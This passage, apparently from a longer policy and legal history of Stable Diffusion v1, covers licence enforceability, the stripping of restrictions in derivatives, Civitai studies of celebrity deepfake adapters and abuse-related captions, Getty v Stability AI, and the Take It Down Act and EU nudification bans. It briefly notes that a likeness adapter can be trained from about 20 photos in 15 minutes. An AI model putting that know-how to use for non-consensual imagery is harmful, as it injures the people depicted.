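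McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted about 40,000 software and model repositories with responsible-AI licences by the end of 2023. They supported the licences but worried that too many versions would confuse users and make the licences less effective. They recommended standard clauses, with room for changes in fields such as medicine. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found such licences on 12.1% of the models on Hugging Face and reported that developers had added, removed and reworded clauses. As its title suggests, whether users obey the clauses is harder to determine.

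The main objection is that the weights may not be protected by copyright, which could leave nothing to license. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that a licence depends on owning something that others need permission to use. Copyright protects human expression, but weights are numbers produced by a training process, and a court may well regard them as purely functional.

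The developer could instead try to enforce the terms as a contract. Henderson and Lemley expect this to be difficult too, because American courts increasingly reject contract claims that would restrict copying allowed by copyright law. Many users will never have entered a valid contract. Even a valid contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so it does not cover a stranger who finds a generated picture online and shares it.

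Henderson and Lemley's strongest practical evidence is that by December 2024 no model developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms, though some accounts had been suspended. They call non-consensual intimate images made with models like Stable Diffusion "perfect test cases", yet no developer had sued over them. They don't think cost fully explains this, since the companies are among the largest in the world and some lawyers would work for free.

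The point about cost is weaker for Stable Diffusion v1. The licence's copyright notice lists Rombach, Esser and unnamed contributors, and two researchers would struggle to pursue anonymous forum users. Stability AI might also have been entitled to sue, because the definition of "Licensor" includes those who distribute the model. The legal argument is also limited because it concerns American law. CompVis was in Munich and the licence does not specify which country's law applies, so a German court might reach a different result.

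One dispute over Stable Diffusion led to a formal complaint, but it concerned ownership rather than enforcement of Attachment A. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take down version 1.5, which Runway, the company where Esser worked, had published. In the discussion thread *Legal issue(s)*, Runway replied that there had been "no breach of IP" and pointed to the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence. Stability AI withdrew the request.

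Henderson and Lemley have the better case on lawsuits, at least until a court rules otherwise. They regret part of their conclusion because it also weakens terms they consider worthwhile, and they recommend that legislators ban harmful uses directly and that developers rely more on technical measures. The licence may still influence companies and give websites a reason to remove a model without a court's involvement, but users can only follow restrictions they know about.

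### Restrictions lost in reuse

Recent studies suggest that the restrictions often disappear when people build on a model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models from Hugging Face into more than 136,000 software projects on GitHub. They examined 362,424 links between a model and a project and classed 35.5% as licence violations. In most of those cases, the model had a licence written for machine learning, often with restrictions on use, and the project had a standard open-source licence without them. Only 0.4% of projects kept the terms of such a model licence.

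The finding covers many licences besides Stable Diffusion's, and it probably overstates the number of legal breaches. Jewitt and colleagues looked for code that loads a model by name. Such code may only download the weights from their original page, where the original licence still applies, and its author can license the code itself freely. The violation rate also depends on the rules for comparing licences, and it was 3.2% under a European Union scheme that leaves out machine-learning licences.

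*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences also tend to change from restrictive to permissive as developers adapt models. The restrictive licences include the OpenRAIL family. Removing the restrictions from a derivative of Stable Diffusion v1 breaches paragraph 4. The next user sees only the permissive licence and has to trace the model back to its source to learn that Attachment A exists.

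## What happened to the excluded uses, September 2022 to December 2026

On 22 September 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion's public release, Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, wrote to the national security adviser and the head of the White House science office about its misuse. In the letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, she complained that anyone could use the model "without any hard restrictions". People had already posted generated pictures of violently beaten Asian women in chat rooms, and several threads on 4chan were devoted to pornography made with the model, some of it depicting real people. Eshoo urged the officials to consider export controls on such releases.

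Eshoo was right about the restrictions, if "hard" means technical. She noted that users could easily get round the safety checker by changing the open code. But her claim that Stability AI took "no discernable steps" against misuse goes too far, since she herself described two, the checker and the licence. She also quoted Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, telling people who wanted to make pornographic or offensive pictures to "make it on your own GPUs when the model is released". Eshoo read this as instructions for misuse. It could also be a refusal to host such pictures, but on either reading Mostaque expected people to make them.

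Eshoo guessed that people had made sexual images of children on their own computers, calling it "plausible and probable", but admitted that nobody could know how many.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) replied in October. Ryan Khurana, who wrote it, had an interest in the outcome because he worked for the generative AI company WOMBO.ai. He argued that every general-purpose tool has bad uses, and that the law should punish people who break it rather than restrict the tool, as it does with Photoshop. American free-speech law also protects a lot of repugnant material. He pointed out that Stability AI's hosted service did restrict harmful content, and that developers had used the open code to rebuild many of DALL-E 2's features at much lower cost.

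Khurana's case for open release is strongest on the benefits, which Eshoo mostly passed over. It is weaker on punishing offenders after the fact, because someone first has to find them, and a picture made at home doesn't have its maker's name on it.

### Stable Diffusion 2 and the later cards

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2, which it trained from scratch, on 24 November 2022. The company still set rules for users, but it also removed explicit images from the training data so that the model would be worse at producing them wherever it ran.

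Mostaque said the company removed explicit images from Stable Diffusion v2 to prevent people from generating images of child abuse. A model that has learned what both children and explicit images look like can combine the two, and he told users that an open model could not contain both: "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW" (material not safe for work). The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that some users accused the company of censorship. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community project for unrestricted models, objected that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing anything. Mostaque replied that no critic had explained why a model should include both kinds of image, and that anyone who wanted explicit content could train it back in.

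Mostaque said that adding content to a model was much easier than removing it, so version 2's filter made misuse harder but didn't prevent it. Anyone who disliked version 2 could also still use version 1.

Users also found that version 2 was worse at imitating living artists, and some suspected another deliberate restriction. Mostaque attributed the change to a new text encoder, whose training data contained fewer artists and celebrities. If he was right, version 2 became less suited to impersonation partly by accident.

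The card for Stable Diffusion 2 repeats the eight misuses with a note that they apply "in the same way" to the new model. The card for Stable Diffusion XL, from 2023, drops the list but keeps the clause on out-of-scope use, and Stability AI's later cards refer users to a company-wide acceptable use policy. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a judgment in a lawsuit by the picture agency Getty Images, quotes the out-of-scope clause as common to all three generations of cards. It also notes that the version 2 card discloses adult, violent and sexual content in the training data and describes the filter as a partial remedy, while the XL cards do not mention the subject.

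### Models made to depict real people

The best measurements of abuse concern fine-tuned derivatives. Most of these are now adapters, small files that modify a full model and can't run without it. The usual technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that 20 pictures of a person, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and about 15 minutes can be enough to train an adapter that depicts them.

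Researchers collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women. The tag is misleading, since one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one such model, while a single user had shared 975.

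Wagner and Cetinic studied the same website over the same two years in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), so the two counts largely overlap and shouldn't be added together. They gathered data on 231,252 models and 40.6 million images. Civitai's marker for real people was on 33,804 adapters, about 15% of the total. After merging duplicates and discarding unclear cases, they were left with 16,078 named individuals. Actors were the largest group, and among women, pornographic performers came second. A language model inferred the professions from the names, so those rankings are approximate.

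Neither study shows how many sexual images people made. Hawkins and colleagues generated none, for ethical reasons, and a download could lead to no pictures or to thousands. Creators had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". The second figure probably understates how many were intended for nude images, because Civitai prohibited explicit pictures of real people and creators who tagged a model "nude" risked having it removed. Its rules did not clearly prohibit the models themselves, so a creator could upload a model of an actress with a few non-explicit sample pictures, and anyone who downloaded it could make explicit ones at home.

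How much of this rests on Stable Diffusion v1 is uncertain, because neither study separates it from later versions. The closest evidence comes from a second sample, in which Hawkins and colleagues labelled 15,349 models by hand:

| Base model | Models examined | Depicting real people | Downloads of those on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, all versions | 10,991 | 810 (7.3%) | 759,049 |
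| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) | 721,705 |

The company Black Forest Labs released Flux, a newer open model, in August 2024. In about five months, Flux had overtaken the whole Stable Diffusion family in the number of deepfake models in the sample. The sample is far from a full count, because it includes only models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names and leaves out rarely downloaded ones.

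Even so, version 1 probably started the trade. The first celebrity model appeared on Civitai in November 2022, before Stable Diffusion XL or Flux existed. Wagner and Cetinic also traced nearly all of the site's ten most downloaded full models to either XL or version 1.5, the last of the v1 line, and none to version 2, which had filtered training data. Users may have avoided version 2 for reasons other than the filter, such as the loss of artists' styles, but the filter can't have protected many people if so few users wanted the model.

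The figures also partly support Khurana. Fewer than one in ten of the Stable Diffusion derivatives in the hand-labelled sample advertised a real person, and only 3.7% advertised sexual content. Most people who adapted the model apparently had other purposes, though that does little to lessen the harm to the women depicted in the other models.

### Images of children

Mostaque's worry about children also applied to v1, perhaps more than he knew. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the collection of links from which CompVis drew its training images, pointed to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. During the Getty trial, Stability AI's own lawyers put it to a witness that the collection had originally contained such material. CompVis used subsets of the collection, so this does not establish how much of the material v1 was trained on.

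Wagner and Cetinic also examined the captions that creators had used to train popular derivative models on Civitai. Among models with readable captions, about 5.6% had captions that included terms for sexualised depictions of young children. These models learned to connect those terms with pictures. The terms don't prove that the training pictures were photographs or that a creator chose the words, because most creators had used automatic captioning tools built on an anime website's vocabulary.

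Civitai took child abuse imagery more seriously than deepfakes of adults. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for such imagery and removing roughly five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site designed for photorealistic pictures of minors. This suggests a website can keep such models out of public view when it tries, but neither study covers private exchanges.

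### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London in January 2023, after finding that Stable Diffusion sometimes added a garbled copy of Getty's watermark to the pictures it generated. The model had learned the watermark from Getty's photographs. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claims about training and about copied pictures. It still argued that the watermarks infringed its trade marks and that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the UK.

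Before ruling on the watermarks, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had to decide who had released v1. Getty pointed to emails in which Mostaque called it "our" model. The judge found that Stability AI had funded, assisted and advertised the work, but that CompVis had published the weights on its own GitHub and Hugging Face pages. Stability AI's website only linked to those pages. Eshoo's letter was therefore wrong to treat the release as Stability AI's alone.

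| Version and route | Was Stability AI responsible for the release? | Trade mark infringement |
|---|---|---|
| v1-1 to v1-4, downloaded from the CompVis pages | No | Claim failed |
| v1-1 to v1-4, through Stability AI's programming interface; v1-4 on its website DreamStudio | Yes | Found in part |
| Version 1.5 | Not part of the case | Not decided |
| Version 2 | Yes, including downloads | Found in part |
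| Stable Diffusion XL and version 1.6 | Yes | Not found |

Getty had not sued CompVis and had expressly declined to argue that Stability AI shared liability with the researchers. The court therefore did not decide whether CompVis could be liable for its own release.

An insider, Apolinário Passos of Hugging Face, saw the model card partly as a defence for its publishers. On 8 August 2022, two weeks before the public release, he warned in a group chat that giving the open model and the commercial service the same name was a public relations risk, because someone might use the open model to generate "horrible things" and blame Stable Diffusion. For a purely academic model, he wrote, one could answer by pointing to the card, which acknowledged bias and advised against use in production.

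Stability AI similarly argued in court that users alone were responsible for what they generated, since they wrote the prompts and had accepted the terms. It also argued that anyone who asked for a "news photo" was using the model outside its scope and would know from the card that they were responsible for the result.

The High Court of Justice rejected this. Hany Farid, Getty's technical expert, compared the model with Photoshop, as Khurana had, but drew the opposite conclusion, because a Photoshop user controls every pixel while someone who prompts an image model has no say over what it learned. The judge found it hard to see how users could control when a watermark appeared, since nobody wants one across a picture. She accepted that people who downloaded the model would understand from the card that news photographs were out of scope, but many DreamStudio users would not. In her view,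 neither group would think the watermark was solely their responsibility, and in any event "out of scope use is not misuse".

The ruling gives legal weight to the distinction between a model's limitations and its deliberate abuse, which the card draws but puts under a single heading. A warning about what a model can't do didn't make users responsible for a defect they hadn't asked for. The judge's reasoning suggests that users would be responsible for deliberate abuse. She agreed that people who prompt a model for child abuse images bear the criminal responsibility, and she contrasted pornography and violence, which users seek out, with watermarks, which they don't. These remarks came in a trade mark case, so they are a weak guide to how a court would treat a claim by someone depicted in a deepfake.

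Both sides sought permission to appeal. In December 2025 the judge granted it to Getty on the "infringing copy" question and refused it to Stability AI on trade marks, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Stability AI could still ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Getty's appeal went ahead in 2026, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the hearing. A win for Getty could lead to damages or a ban on distributing a model in the UK, even if its developer trained it abroad. A win would probably not affect the CompVis checkpoints, because Getty had accepted that its copyright claim over them failed if Stability AI had not published them.

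### Withdrawn models and their copies

At the December 2025 hearing, the judge noted that the infringing versions had been retired and that the public could no longer use them. For v1, this was true only of Stability AI's own services, and the ruling covered only those services. The weights CompVis had published were still on Hugging Face. In June 2026, the page for v1-1, the least trained of the four checkpoints, showed 69,003 downloads in the previous month and still included the full misuse text.

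Version 1.5 is a better test because its publisher tried to withdraw it. Runway deleted the model's Hugging Face page in August 2024, but other people had copies and soon uploaded one to the same site under nearly the same name. Around the start of 2025, Hawkins and colleagues recorded over 3 million monthly downloads of version 1.5, almost three times the figure for the main version of Flux. In October 2022, Stability AI had put total downloads of the open model at just over 200,000.

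Software often downloads a model automatically each time it starts on a new machine, so 3 million downloads could come from far fewer people, many of them researchers or businesses. Even if the count greatly overstates the number of users, the model was still in heavy use months after its publisher had removed it.

Derivative models are no easier to withdraw. Civitai banned models made to depict real people in May 2025, and in July the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited content that depicts people without their consent. Before the move, Hawkins and colleagues had found almost 200 such models on Hugging Face and concluded that the company acted mostly in response to complaints.

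### Laws that bind people and services directly

The US Take It Down Act became law in May 2025 and, unlike a licence, applies whether or not someone has agreed to it. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, including computer-generated images that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publication was meant to cause harm or did cause it. The Act requires consent from the person depicted, whereas the card refers to the consent of viewers.

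Since May 2026, the Act has also required websites and apps that mainly host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it. The Federal Trade Commission can enforce this requirement.

Neither duty applies to someone who only publishes weights. The crime is publishing an image, so a man who makes a nude picture of a colleague and keeps it to himself does not commit it. The duty to remove content also covers only images. Under the Act, a site like Civitai would have to take down a reported picture but not the model that produced it.

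The European Union has banned the tools themselves. Its ban on AI "nudification" apps, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act, whose prohibitions apply to those who put an AI system on the European market or into service, and to those who use one professionally. The Act's exemption for free and open-source software does not cover prohibited practices.

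It is less clear whether the ban applies to a publisher of general-purpose weights. Under the AI Act, weights alone are a model rather than an AI system, which needs further parts such as a user interface. The Act also defines placing on the market as first supply, and CompVis first supplied its checkpoints in 2022. The ban therefore probably does not cover the researchers, but it does cover a developer who now builds a nudification app on their weights and offers it in Europe, even for free.
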